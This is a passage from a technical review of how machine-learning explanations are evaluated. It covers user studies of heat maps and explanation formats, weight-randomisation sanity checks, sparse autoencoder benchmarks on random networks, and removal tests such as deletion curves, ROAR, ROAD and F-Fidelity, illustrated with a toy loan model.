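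The researchers simulated a classifier that always chose the right class, so they knew the true explanation for every graph. They varied the accuracy of the heat maps by shifting the highlighting sideways, so that 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the true feature, without changing its general appearance. Each of the 200 participants saw heat maps of only one accuracy level. They practised on 20 graphs, with feedback after each prediction, and then classified 20 more without feedback. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

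| Overlap with the true feature | Mean prediction accuracy | Standard deviation (points) | Named the true rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 23.7 | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17.9 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 13.1 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 12.5 | 2 of 48 |

Prediction accuracy was 14.6 percentage points lower at 70% overlap than at 100%, and 16.5 points lower at 55%; both differences were statistically significant. Accuracy fell by only 1.9 points between 70% and 55%, and the data ruled out a drop of 10 points or more (two extra errors in 20). Baer and colleagues think this pattern suggests a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70% overlap, below which further errors in the heat map make little difference.

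The result for the step from 100% to 85% was inconclusive. The estimated drop was 6.6 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a drop of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7, so mild errors in the heat map may do substantial harm or none.

A steady decline that reaches a floor would also fit these numbers. The drop from 85% to 70% overlap was 8.1 points, not much larger than the one before it. At 70%, people were already within 4.4 points of guessing, so accuracy had little room to fall further. Testing more overlap levels between 100% and 70%, as Baer and colleagues suggest for future work, would help show whether there is a threshold.

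The averages also hide a split between participants. With perfect heat maps, 23 of the 51 participants classified at least 16 of the 20 graphs correctly, while another group stayed near chance. At 70% and 55% overlap, nobody got more than 15 right. Less accurate heat maps reduced the number of people who worked out what to do, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

Baer and colleagues also asked participants what pattern the classifier used. Even with perfect heat maps, only 14 of 51 people correctly named the peaks and valleys. Another 31 named something else, such as the overall trend, and 6 found no pattern or described only the heat map. Of the 23 people who predicted best, 12 named the true rule, 9 a wrong one, and 2 reported no pattern. Some of the other 11 may have learned to use the heat map without understanding the classifier, and some may have understood the rule but struggled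 to put it into words.

Every group saw a heat map, so the experiment does not show how people would have done without one. The less accurate heat maps may have been merely useless, or they may have drawn attention away from the part of the graph that mattered. But inaccurate heat maps don't account for all the mistakes, because 31 people named the wrong pattern after seeing perfect ones.

### When the explanation is accurate but people read too much into it

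Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, isolated over-interpretation by using only explanations whose accuracy they could guarantee. They trained two simple models, a decision tree and a logistic regression (which adds up weighted features), to predict disease risk from health measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI). They then recruited 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Each person saw four kinds of explanation for one of the two models:

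- **Feature importance:** a bar chart of how much the model relies on each feature overall.
- **Decision surface:** a plot of how one person's prediction changes as two features vary and the others stay fixed.
- **Counterfactual:** a sentence giving the smallest change that would alter one person's prediction.
- **Model architecture:** the tree itself, or the equation with a table of its weights.

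After each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them, so the right answer to the other was always "cannot infer". For example, the bar chart showed whether glucose was the most important feature. It didn't show whether a higher BMI and insulin level would raise the predicted risk, because the bars gave only the size of each feature's effect, not its direction.

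People answered the settled statement correctly 85% of the time for decision surfaces, 68% for feature importance, 53% for counterfactuals and 50% for model architecture. They did much worse on the open statements, where the best result was 39%, for counterfactuals. Random guessing among the three answers would give 33%.

Many of the mistakes were about which features mattered most. People who saw a decision surface tended to think the two plotted features were the most influential, even though the researchers had picked them at random from those with non-zero importance. People drew the same conclusion about the features in a counterfactual. They also tended to treat the feature at the top of a decision tree as the most important, though it isn't always.

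Participants rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. On the settled statements, those who answered correctly were more confident than those who didn't. On the open statements this was reversed, and those who recognised they couldn't tell were less confident than those who gave an unsupported answer. The reversal was statistically significant for feature importance and model architecture, but not for the other two formats.

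Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations people find easy to understand are more likely to mislead them. Participants rated bar charts and decision surfaces as the easiest formats. With these two formats, they did best on statements that the explanation settled but worst on statements that it left open. Xuan and colleagues suspect that confirmation bias plays a part, since people who see a feature change one prediction may assume that it is the most important feature. They suggest pairing explanations so that each provides information the other lacks, but did not test this.

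The evidence that easier formats mislead more is fairly thin. The study tested only four formats, each with its own statements, and some statements may have been more tempting than others. Participants found model architecture hard to understand, but they did not do significantly better on its open statements than on those for the two easy formats. Counterfactuals are therefore the only clear case of a harder format that people misread less. (Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, also found that people considered counterfactuals less understandable, although counterfactuals improved accuracy on loan decisions.) The trade-off also did not appear between individuals. People who did well on the settled statements scored about the same on the open ones as everyone else.

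Some of the wrong answers may have come from prior knowledge rather than from the explanations. Someone who already knows that a high BMI is linked to diabetes could agree that it raises the predicted risk without thinking that the bar chart shows this, and the inference may even be true of the model. But people were asked to judge what followed from the explanation, and most failed to notice when nothing followed from it.

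### Feeling that you understand

People often overestimate how well they understand complicated things. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people rated their understanding of a device or natural phenomenon lower after having to explain how it worked. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people using Shapley values. Their model predicted loan defaults from seven features by combining the votes of 100 decision trees. Participants explored a table of loan requests in which the colour of each entry showed whether it raised or lowered the predicted risk. They then described how the model worked, predicted its behaviour on eight questions, and saw the correct answers. After each stage, they rated their understanding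 from 1 to 7.

Among 107 online participants, the average rating was 4.33 after they saw only the predictions, rose to 4.75 after they explored the Shapley values, and fell to 3.64 by the end. They answered an average of 2.66 of the eight questions correctly, compared with the 1.86 expected from guessing. Another 40 participants, who had a moderator, answered an average of 2.85 correctly, and their average rating fell from 4.60 to 3.73.

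People clearly overestimated their understanding, but it is less clear how much the explanations contributed. The online participants already rated their understanding above the middle of the scale before they saw any Shapley values. Their ratings fell significantly only after they saw their test results, and a poor result would lower most people's opinion of their understanding. But in the moderated group, ratings also fell significantly when people had to write down how the model worked.

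Baer and colleagues found that self-ratings were informative only under favourable conditions. With perfect heat maps, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 70% overlap 40% still agreed, as did 37% at 55%, where average performance was close to guessing. Correlations between prediction accuracy and the five self-ratings ranged from 0.28 to 0.43 with perfect heat maps, but were mostly near zero at the other levels. Even with perfect heat maps, the ratings correlated with accuracy mainly among people who predicted well. These were exploratory analyses of small groups, but they suggest that a satisfaction survey is a poor way to tell whether an explanation is misleading people.

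Explanations can mislead data scientists too. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists examine an income-prediction model with one of two explanation tools. One tool showed SHAP values, and the other plotted a model simple enough to show one feature at a time. The researchers built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they changed the age of some high earners to 38, which created a suspicious spike in the model's predictions at that age. One participant commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

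Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and showed about half of them charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. This group was sensibly less confident in the model than the others, but no less confident that the explanations were reasonable, and they considered the model just as ready for deployment.

The 2020 study had no comparison group without explanation tools. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) included one in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, an experiment with 119 machine learning practitioners. Practitioners with the tools spent about a fifth as much time on the task as those without them, and were 17% less accurate about the data and the model. The researchers attribute this to bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough. Experts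 can therefore understand a model less well with an explanation than without one, if they stop looking too soon because of it.

### Does a higher fidelity score mean better understanding?

Researchers often use fidelity scores to choose between explanation methods, assuming that a more faithful method helps people understand the model better. Colin and colleagues tested this with 1,150 participants and six methods for making heat maps. Participants studied five images along with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new images. They did this three times. Only some participants saw heat maps while studying.

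The results varied by task. For a model that used the background to tell huskies from wolves, Grad-CAM heat maps raised people's prediction accuracy by about a third relative to the group without explanations. On a task with leaves from two plant families, the best methods raised accuracy by about 13%. None of the six methods helped on a third task, in which the model often confused two species of fox.

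Colin and colleagues measured fidelity by removing the pixels ranked highest in each heat map and recording how much the model's score fell. This measure did not predict which methods would help people. If anything, methods with higher fidelity scores were slightly less useful on the two tasks where heat maps helped.

They suggest that the heat maps failed on the foxes because a heat map shows which region of an image the model uses, but not which feature of that region it responds to. Highlighting an animal's ears does not show whether the model is responding to their pointed tips or their broad base. Consistent with this, heat maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. A more faithful heat map might locate the ears more precisely but would still leave out the detail people need.

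Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, also found little connection between heat maps' scores and human performance. They asked 320 non-experts to judge whether an image classifier's labels were correct, and scored each heat map by how well it matched a box that a person had drawn around the object. The correlation between a heat map's score and people's accuracy was never higher than 0.22. These scores measured plausibility rather than fidelity.

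The comparison by Colin and colleagues is more relevant, but the heat maps from their six methods differed in appearance and complexity as well as fidelity. A faithful but cluttered heat map might be harder to use than a cleaner, less faithful one. Baer and colleagues avoided this problem by changing only the position of the highlighting. They also used abstract graphs, so participants could not rely on what they knew about dogs or foxes. Their experiment is therefore much better evidence that large errors in an explanation harm understanding.

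A slightly higher fidelity score may not help anyone. Baer and colleagues think differences like the one between 100% and 85% overlap are plausible between real methods, but their data could not resolve that comparison. It is also unclear where real methods would fall on their scale, because they measured overlap with a known feature, whereas most fidelity tests change the input and observe the model's output.

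The classifier in their experiment never made a mistake, so an explanation that was right about the classifier was also right about the task. Real models make mistakes and learn bad rules, and a faithful explanation of a bad rule may look faulty. Someone who sees a heat map highlight the snow behind a husky could conclude that the heat map is broken. The improvement on the husky task suggests that many people can avoid this error when they see several examples, but Baer and colleagues propose testing this by varying the accuracy of the model and of the explanation separately.

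## Testing whether an explanation depends on the model

An engineer can detect some faulty explanations without knowing the correct one by replacing a network's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, with random ones. This destroys everything the network learned. If an explanation method still gives the same explanation for the same input, that explanation can't be describing what the network learned.

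The loan model has no weights, but we can replace its rule with an arbitrary one that refuses everyone with the postcode flag. The applicant with all three features is still refused. The baseline Shapley values correctly change from 1/2 for late payments, 1/2 for high debt and 0 for the postcode flag to 0, 0 and 1. If a method still attributed the refusal to late payments and high debt, its explanation would describe lending in general rather than this model.

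### Random weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests of whether saliency maps depend on the model. In the first, they randomised the weights of trained image networks in stages, from the output layer back to the input, and recomputed the saliency maps after each stage. They compared the new maps with the originals using two rank correlations of the pixel scores (one keeping the plus and minus signs, one ignoring them), a comparison of the edges in the two maps, and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch.

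Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially, but guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same however much of the network was random. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, which gives cleaner pictures. Maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM, also stayed almost the same.

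The result for integrated gradients depended on the measure. A bird was still recognisable in the maps after several stages of randomisation, and the maps still strongly resembled the originals on measures that ignore signs. With signs included, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) compared eight methods on images and found that all those that leave the gradient unmodified were sensitive to random weights.

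For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised over 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. A method that explains how images relate to labels should give different maps for such a network than for one trained on the correct labels. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten 0.

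An edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps, even though it uses no model or training data. Someone who expects a heat map to outline the bird could easily accept either picture as an explanation of why a network answered "bird".

Adebayo and colleagues give two reasons why a map can look sensible without the learned weights. First, some methods multiply the gradient by the pixel's value, or nearly do. A black pixel with value 0 then scores 0 whatever the weights are, so the map of a white digit on a black background traces the digit even if the gradient is random. Second, image networks apply the same small filters at every position. In a network with one such layer, the gradient is constant across an even patch of the image and changes at edges, so edges stand out. The researchers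 suggest something similar may happen in deeper networks.

### The role of the task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that these results may reflect the images more than the methods. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a correct map for the trained network should highlight it, but a random network that preserves the digit's shape could give much the same map. Many ImageNet photographs also show one centred object.

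They therefore built tasks in which a trained network has to use one object and ignore another. In one task, each image paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label always came from the group that included espresso. Guided backpropagation highlighted both halves of the image for a random network but only the espresso for the trained network. The plain gradient also highlighted only the espresso for the trained network. Guided backpropagation also distinguished trained from random networks on tasks with altered digits.

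The evidence is example images for two methods, but one clear counterexample is enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation always ignores the weights. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) concludes more generally that failure on one task does not show that a method is insensitive to the weights on every task. The failure is still serious on that task, because an engineer debugging a digit classifier can't learn much from maps that would look the same if the classifier had never been trained.

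### Noise and surviving structure

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that guided backpropagation did worse than gradient methods when they randomised the network, but better when they blurred the highest-scoring parts of an image and measured the drop in the model's output. They trace this conflict between the two kinds of test to two problems with randomisation.

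One problem is that noisy maps do too well. For two maps A and B, SSIM includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Identical maps give 1. Unrelated noise has a covariance of zero, so the factor is close to 0, which counts as an excellent result. A method that ignored the model and returned fresh random scores each time would be among the best. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so the test may favour gradient methods for the wrong reason.

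The other problem is that randomising from the output backwards leaves much of the network intact at first. If the early layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the later layers can't either, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after the later layers are randomised. Strong signals from the early layers also tend to stay influential. For example, a unit with random weights might have two equally numerous groups of inputs, one ten times as active as the other. If the more active group pushes the unit up, a theorem in the paper implies that the less active group has only about a 3% chance of pushing it up at least as much.

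Some networks have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, the scores for its 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the originals. A faithful explanation should therefore change only a little, so a method whose explanations change more is less faithful.

Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether random weights affect a method's explanations at all, but that it should not be used to rank the methods that pass. Their argument about ranking is convincing, but it is a weaker defence of guided backpropagation against the original result. Adebayo and colleagues eventually randomised every layer, leaving no learned weights, and the maps still barely changed.

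### A repaired test

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two modified versions of the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). One of them, Smooth MPRT, randomises the model's parameters from the input upwards. It averages each map over about 50 slightly altered copies of the image before comparing it with the original map, which removes much of the noise. Gradient methods did worse under this test. The largest gap between methods in structural similarity (SSIM) shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

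Efficient MPRT drops the comparison between maps. It measures how disordered the explanation is before and after randomising the whole network:

score = (ξ(after) − ξ(before)) / ξ(before).

Here ξ is the entropy of a histogram of the pixel scores. It is low if most pixels have similar scores and high if the scores are spread evenly over the range. A good method should give a map with higher entropy for a random network than for the trained one, and so a positive test score. A method that returns noise gives about the same entropy for both networks, so its test score is close to 0. This addresses Binder and colleagues' first objection.

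The new test ranked guided backpropagation above the plain gradient, the reverse of the original finding. It usually ranked random scores near the bottom, though in some settings it ranked established methods such as Grad-CAM lower. Hedström and colleagues also rated the tests from 0 to 1, based on whether their results stayed stable under minor disturbances and changed under major ones. One of the two modified tests came first in all 16 comparisons, but often by small margins, and all the ratings for the three tests fell between 0.52 and 0.74.

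Every explanation method tested changed at least somewhat when the network was randomized, so all of them pass the yes-or-no version of the test. This result supports Yona and Greenfeld's warning that a carefully run test might be so easy to pass that it can't tell methods apart.

### Why passing is not enough

The loan model shows how a method can pass this test and still mislead. Under the original rule, Shapley values based on conditional averages gave all three features 1/12, including the postcode flag, which the rule didn't use. If the model instead refuses everyone with the flag, late payments, high debt and the flag score 1/4, 0 and 1/4, because in the bank's records the flag is present exactly when late payments are. The method passes because its scores depend on the model, but it now credits late payments, which the new rule doesn't use.

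Failing this test can therefore rule out a method for a particular task, provided that randomising the weights changed the behaviour being explained. A method that passes may still identify the wrong features, because the test only shows that its explanations depend on the model in some way. Checking the features requires tests that change the input or compare explanations with a known answer.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

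The same check applies to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE can split a network's activity into tens of thousands of patterns, so researchers usually automate naming them. A language model reads texts that activate a pattern and writes a description, then that model or another uses the description to predict where the pattern will be active. The pattern gets a high interpretability score if the predictions are accurate.

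In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They also ran a control in which each occurrence of a word entered the model as fresh random numbers, so nothing in the input was consistent.

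In the largest model, the interpretability scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one, so the problem grew with model size.

A likely reason is that even a random network responds consistently to the same word. An SAE can learn a feature that is active on one word, and a description of that feature will predict its activity very well. Heap and colleagues checked this by measuring how widely each feature's activity was spread across different words. In the trained models the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random models the features in later layers were still active on only one or a few words. The two kinds of model therefore had different features, but the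 interpretability score did not reflect this.

### Partly random autoencoders

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomised part of the SAE instead. An SAE's encoder determines when each pattern is active, and its decoder stores the direction the pattern adds when the SAE rebuilds the original activity. One baseline had a random encoder that training could not change, and another had a random decoder. In a third, called the soft-frozen decoder, each direction started out random, and training had to keep its cosine similarity with the starting direction at 0.8 or above (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated).

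They trained these baselines and ordinary SAEs on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and compared them on four standard measures. One measure, probing, tests whether a single pattern can identify a concept such as a profession. Another, editing, tests whether changing patterns can alter one fact in the model's output, such as the country Paris is in, without affecting others.

| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Partly random baseline |
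|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These close matches come mostly from the soft-frozen decoder, which is less random than it sounds. Its encoder trains freely, and a decoder direction can stay within the 0.8 limit while reaching a similarity of 0.6 with a new direction unrelated to its starting point. Two random directions in the main model tested would typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so the limit leaves plenty of room for learning.

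The fully frozen baselines give a stricter comparison, and some measures separate them from trained SAEs. Reconstruction fell to about 0.6. Editing scored 0.57 to 0.62 with a frozen decoder, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for a trained SAE. Probing most clearly failed to separate them, since at one setting a frozen decoder and the trained SAE both scored 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of patterns, some will match a concept by chance.

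They also tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. Each data point combined about 20 of 3,200 features, and the SAEs had the right number of patterns and the right level of activity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four SAE designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all common ones. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of patterns active for each input, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three almost none.

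### What the random baselines count against

The results on real language models are mainly evidence against the measures. If a random network or a partly random SAE gets nearly the same score as a trained one, the score is poor evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned, though it may still have done so. Heap and colleagues found more abstract features in trained models, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of evaluation rather than a judgment on SAEs.

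In the artificial data, the true features were known, and three SAE designs missed more than 90% of them. This is direct evidence against those designs, at least if real features resemble the artificial ones. The artificial features occurred independently of one another, unlike real concepts, but Korznikov and colleagues expect more realistic data to be even harder.

### Which measures separate trained from random

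In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six evaluations in SAEBench, the standard test suite for SAEs. Two failed badly, targeted probe perturbation (TPP) and spurious correlation removal (SCR). TPP deletes the patterns most closely tied to one category, such as a profession, and checks that this harms recognition of that category more than recognition of other categories. SCR trains a classifier on biased data, such as data in which all doctors are men, and checks whether deleting the patterns tied to gender reduces the bias.

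When the spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests deleted 500 patterns, scores on both fell as the sparse autoencoders (SAEs) received more training. On artificial data, a perfect SAE built from the true features scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained SAEs when the test deleted 10 patterns, its usual setting. TPP scores at the same setting had almost no correlation with how well an SAE matched the true features.

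The most reliable measure was a version of probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. Repeating it on the same SAE with different random seeds changed the score by about 0.2%, compared with 23% for TPP at one setting. Chanin also checked ordinary probing against the artificial data, where its rank correlation with true quality was between 0.48 and 0.87 for concepts the SAE could capture. He could not check interpretability scores and editing this way because they need real language.

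Chanin estimates that, with a single evaluation of each SAE, a difference is reliable above about 0.016 for interpretability and about 0.035 for single-pattern probing. If the same noise applies to Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs, the interpretability gap of 0.03 in the table above is probably real but small, while the probing gap of the same size could be chance.

Telling similar SAEs apart was much harder. Only seven of 34 scores clearly differed among four variants of one design, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Korznikov and colleagues used artificial data to show that an SAE can reconstruct well and still miss most of the features, so reconstruction scores can't replace the others.

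For image models, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, found only two measures that reliably separated trained SAEs from untrained ones, and they had designed both. The first matches patterns to features that people have labelled in the images, such as a bird's striped belly. SAEs often split a concept into several patterns, so several patterns can match one label together. Larger SAEs get better matches by chance, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

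The second measure uses pairs of images that differ in one labelled feature, such as whether the belly is striped. The patterns matched to "striped belly" should switch on when the stripes appear and off when they disappear. Larger SAEs tended to match the labels better but respond less reliably to these changes, so a good match alone could be misleading.

Both measures count a pattern as interpretable only if it agrees with human labels, so they would not count a pattern that the network relies on but nobody thought to label.

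## Testing whether the named features drive the output

An explanation that depends on the model can still name the wrong features. Removal tests check for this by removing the features the explanation ranks highest and measuring how much the output changes. Comprehensiveness measures the change after removing them all at once, while a deletion curve tracks it as they are removed one by one.

### Deletion and insertion curves

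In *RISE* (2018), Petsiuk, Das and Saenko proposed two tests for heat maps that need no human judges. The deletion test has four steps:

1. Rank the features from most to least important according to the explanation.
2. Remove them in that order, replacing each with a neutral value.
3. Record the model's score for its original answer after each removal.
4. Plot the scores and calculate the area under the curve.

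A small area is a good result because it means that the score fell early.

Suppose a model gives a four-word review a score of 1 for "positive", and the words contribute 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. Removing them in that order produces the scores 1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.05 and 0. The trapezoid rule averages the midpoints of neighbouring scores (0.75, 0.35, 0.125 and 0.025) to give an area of 0.3125. An explanation that ranks the words in reverse produces the scores 1, 0.95, 0.8, 0.5 and 0 and an area of 0.6875, while random rankings give an average area of 0.5.

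The insertion test starts with every feature removed and restores them one at a time, most important first, so a larger area under the output curve indicates a better ranking. The correct ranking of the four words scores 0.6875. Here the insertion test gives no information beyond the deletion test, because the words' contributions are additive.

With the loan model, however, we learn nothing from removing late payments alone, because the refused applicant's high debt keeps the output at 1, so we have to look at the whole curve.

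| Ranking | Scores during deletion | Deletion area (lower is better) | Scores during insertion | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments, high debt, postcode | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 5/6 |
| Late payments, postcode, high debt | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 5/6 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 5/6 |
| Postcode, late payments, high debt | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 5/6 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1/2 |

The model doesn't use the postcode flag, so the flag belongs last. Deletion detects that the flag is too high in the lower two rankings, but gives both the same area. Insertion detects the mistake only when the flag comes first. Together, the two tests can distinguish all three rankings.

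*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) notes that, for images, sharply focused heat maps tend to do better on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion. It prefers deletion, which starts from the real image and at first stays close to it, whereas its version of insertion starts from a black image.

*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) extends both tests to models that predict a quantity instead of a class. It also cites a result from the RISE experiments, in which hiding about 4% of an image's pixels was enough to change the classification. The heat map may have found the crucial pixels, but the result could also have another explanation.

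### Lost evidence or a damaged input

A photograph with patches of black pixels is out-of-distribution, meaning it is unlike the images in the model's training data. The model may give a strange answer to such an image regardless of what the missing pixels showed. A drop in the score can therefore mean that the model relied on those pixels or only that the input is damaged.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, with the average colour. This cut an image network's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels still held most of the information needed to classify the images, so the original network's accuracy fell mainly because the input was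 unfamiliar.

Loan records can have the same problem. The postcode flag and late payments always occur together in the bank's records, so removing only the late payments creates an applicant unlike any the bank has seen. The loan model's rule covers this applicant, but a model trained on the records could produce almost any output.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), which tests networks on the same kind of altered images they were trained on. They computed a heat map for every training and test image, replaced the highest-ranked 10% to 90% of pixels with the average colour, and trained new networks from scratch on the altered images. If an explanation has found the informative pixels, the new networks should do badly.

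On all three image collections, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than a random ranking of the pixels. Without retraining, the same methods had seemed to work. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps for 15 noisy copies of an image, did no better than random. Two variants, SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the scores before averaging them, and VarGrad, which uses their variance, did far better.

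ROAR takes a lot of computation. The full study trained five networks on each of 540 altered datasets. A more basic problem is that ROAR tests these new networks rather than the one the heat maps explain.

Suppose the bank deletes late payments from every record and trains a new model. That model can use the postcode flag instead and still get every decision right. If the bank deletes high debt, no other feature can replace it, and accuracy can't exceed 75% (assuming, as before, that late payments and high debt are independent and each present in half of applicants). The test would make high debt look important and late payments unimportant, although the original model treats them identically. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is gone, which is one reason they test several levels of removal.

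They also use an artificial dataset to support the case for retraining. Only four of its 16 features carry information about the label. They tested the worst possible ranking, which puts the 12 uninformative features first, by removing features in that order. The original model's accuracy fell quickly, wrongly suggesting that the ranking was good, while a retrained model's accuracy held up until they began removing the informative features.

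However, all 16 features share a large noise term. The original linear model can use the 12 uninformative features to estimate this noise and subtract it from the other four. The original model therefore relies on those 12 features, even though a new model could manage without them. So ROAR is better at showing which features contain information about the label than at showing which ones a particular model uses.

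### Filling the gaps less visibly

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found another problem with retraining. Suppose a network must say whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good explanation marks the object, so the test blanks out that side. A retrained network can then get the answer from the position of the blank area, so its accuracy doesn't fall and the good explanation gets a bad score.

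Rong and colleagues express the leak in terms of mutual information, I, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. If C is the class, M is the shape of the removed area and x′ is the altered image, then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. We want to measure I(C; x′ | M), the information about the class in the image's contents once we know which pixels are missing. I(C; M) is what the shape of the missing region reveals about the class on its own, and I(C; M | x′) is what that shape would add once we have the altered image. If every missing pixel is the same grey, the shape is visible in the image, so the last term is zero and doesn't offset the class information that the shape reveals.

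The shapes of the removed areas can leak a lot of information about the correct label. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, a network given only these shapes reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for one given the full images.

Their alternative, RemOve And Debias (ROAD), makes the missing area harder to recognise. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours (1/6 for each adjacent pixel and 1/12 for each diagonal one) and adds a little noise. When neighbouring pixels are missing too, it solves for all the missing values together.

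Rong and colleagues ranked eight explanation methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first, and checked whether the rankings agreed. When they filled the removed pixels with a single colour and retrained the model, the rank correlation was −0.01. With the new fill-in, it was 0.61 with retraining and 0.58 without. Skipping the retraining cut the time to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds to 33. Some disagreement remains, but the two removal orders may partly measure different strengths, such as finding important pixels and finding irrelevant ones.

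A heat map's shape can improve its score under both ROAR and ROAD. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred heat maps without using the model or the images. This blurring can't add information about the model, yet it improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and 78 of 81 under ROAD. The comparisons covered three image collections, nine kinds of map and three levels of removal.

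The likely reason is that blurred maps remove solid patches instead of scattered pixels, which destroys more of the picture. When pixels in bird photographs were chosen without using the model, erasing a random half of them left retrained networks with 71% accuracy, but erasing one random rectangle of the same area left them with only 28%.

Blurring could still make some maps more accurate, just as averaging noisy measurements can improve an estimate without adding information. But the rectangles show that a solid shape is enough to improve a score. This also makes the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad harder to interpret, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that these methods tended to remove whole objects while the others removed more scattered pixels.

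### Fine-tuning a copy on masked inputs

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, get a model used to inputs with missing parts without retraining it for each explanation method. They train a copy of the model a little further on inputs with random parts removed. Because the missing parts are random, not based on an explanation, the copy can't learn to link the shape of a gap to the class. They then test every method on this same copy by removing random selections from the features that each explanation ranks highest. They never remove a larger share of the input than the copy's extra training covered.

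To check F-Fidelity, researchers added increasing amounts of noise to a good explanation and measured whether the test ranked the resulting explanations in the right order. For Grad-CAM explanations on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, a correlation of −1 would have meant a perfect ranking. F-Fidelity scored −0.60, while plain removal scored 0.81 and ROAR scored 0.99, which means ROAR's ranking was almost exactly backwards.

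F-Fidelity takes much less compute than ROAR and avoids the worst of the leak, but it still tests a copy that may have learned to use different features from the original. The limit on removal can also hide joint effects. If we could remove only one of the loan applicant's three features at a time, the output would never change, and every explanation would get the same score.

### Models trained to handle missing inputs

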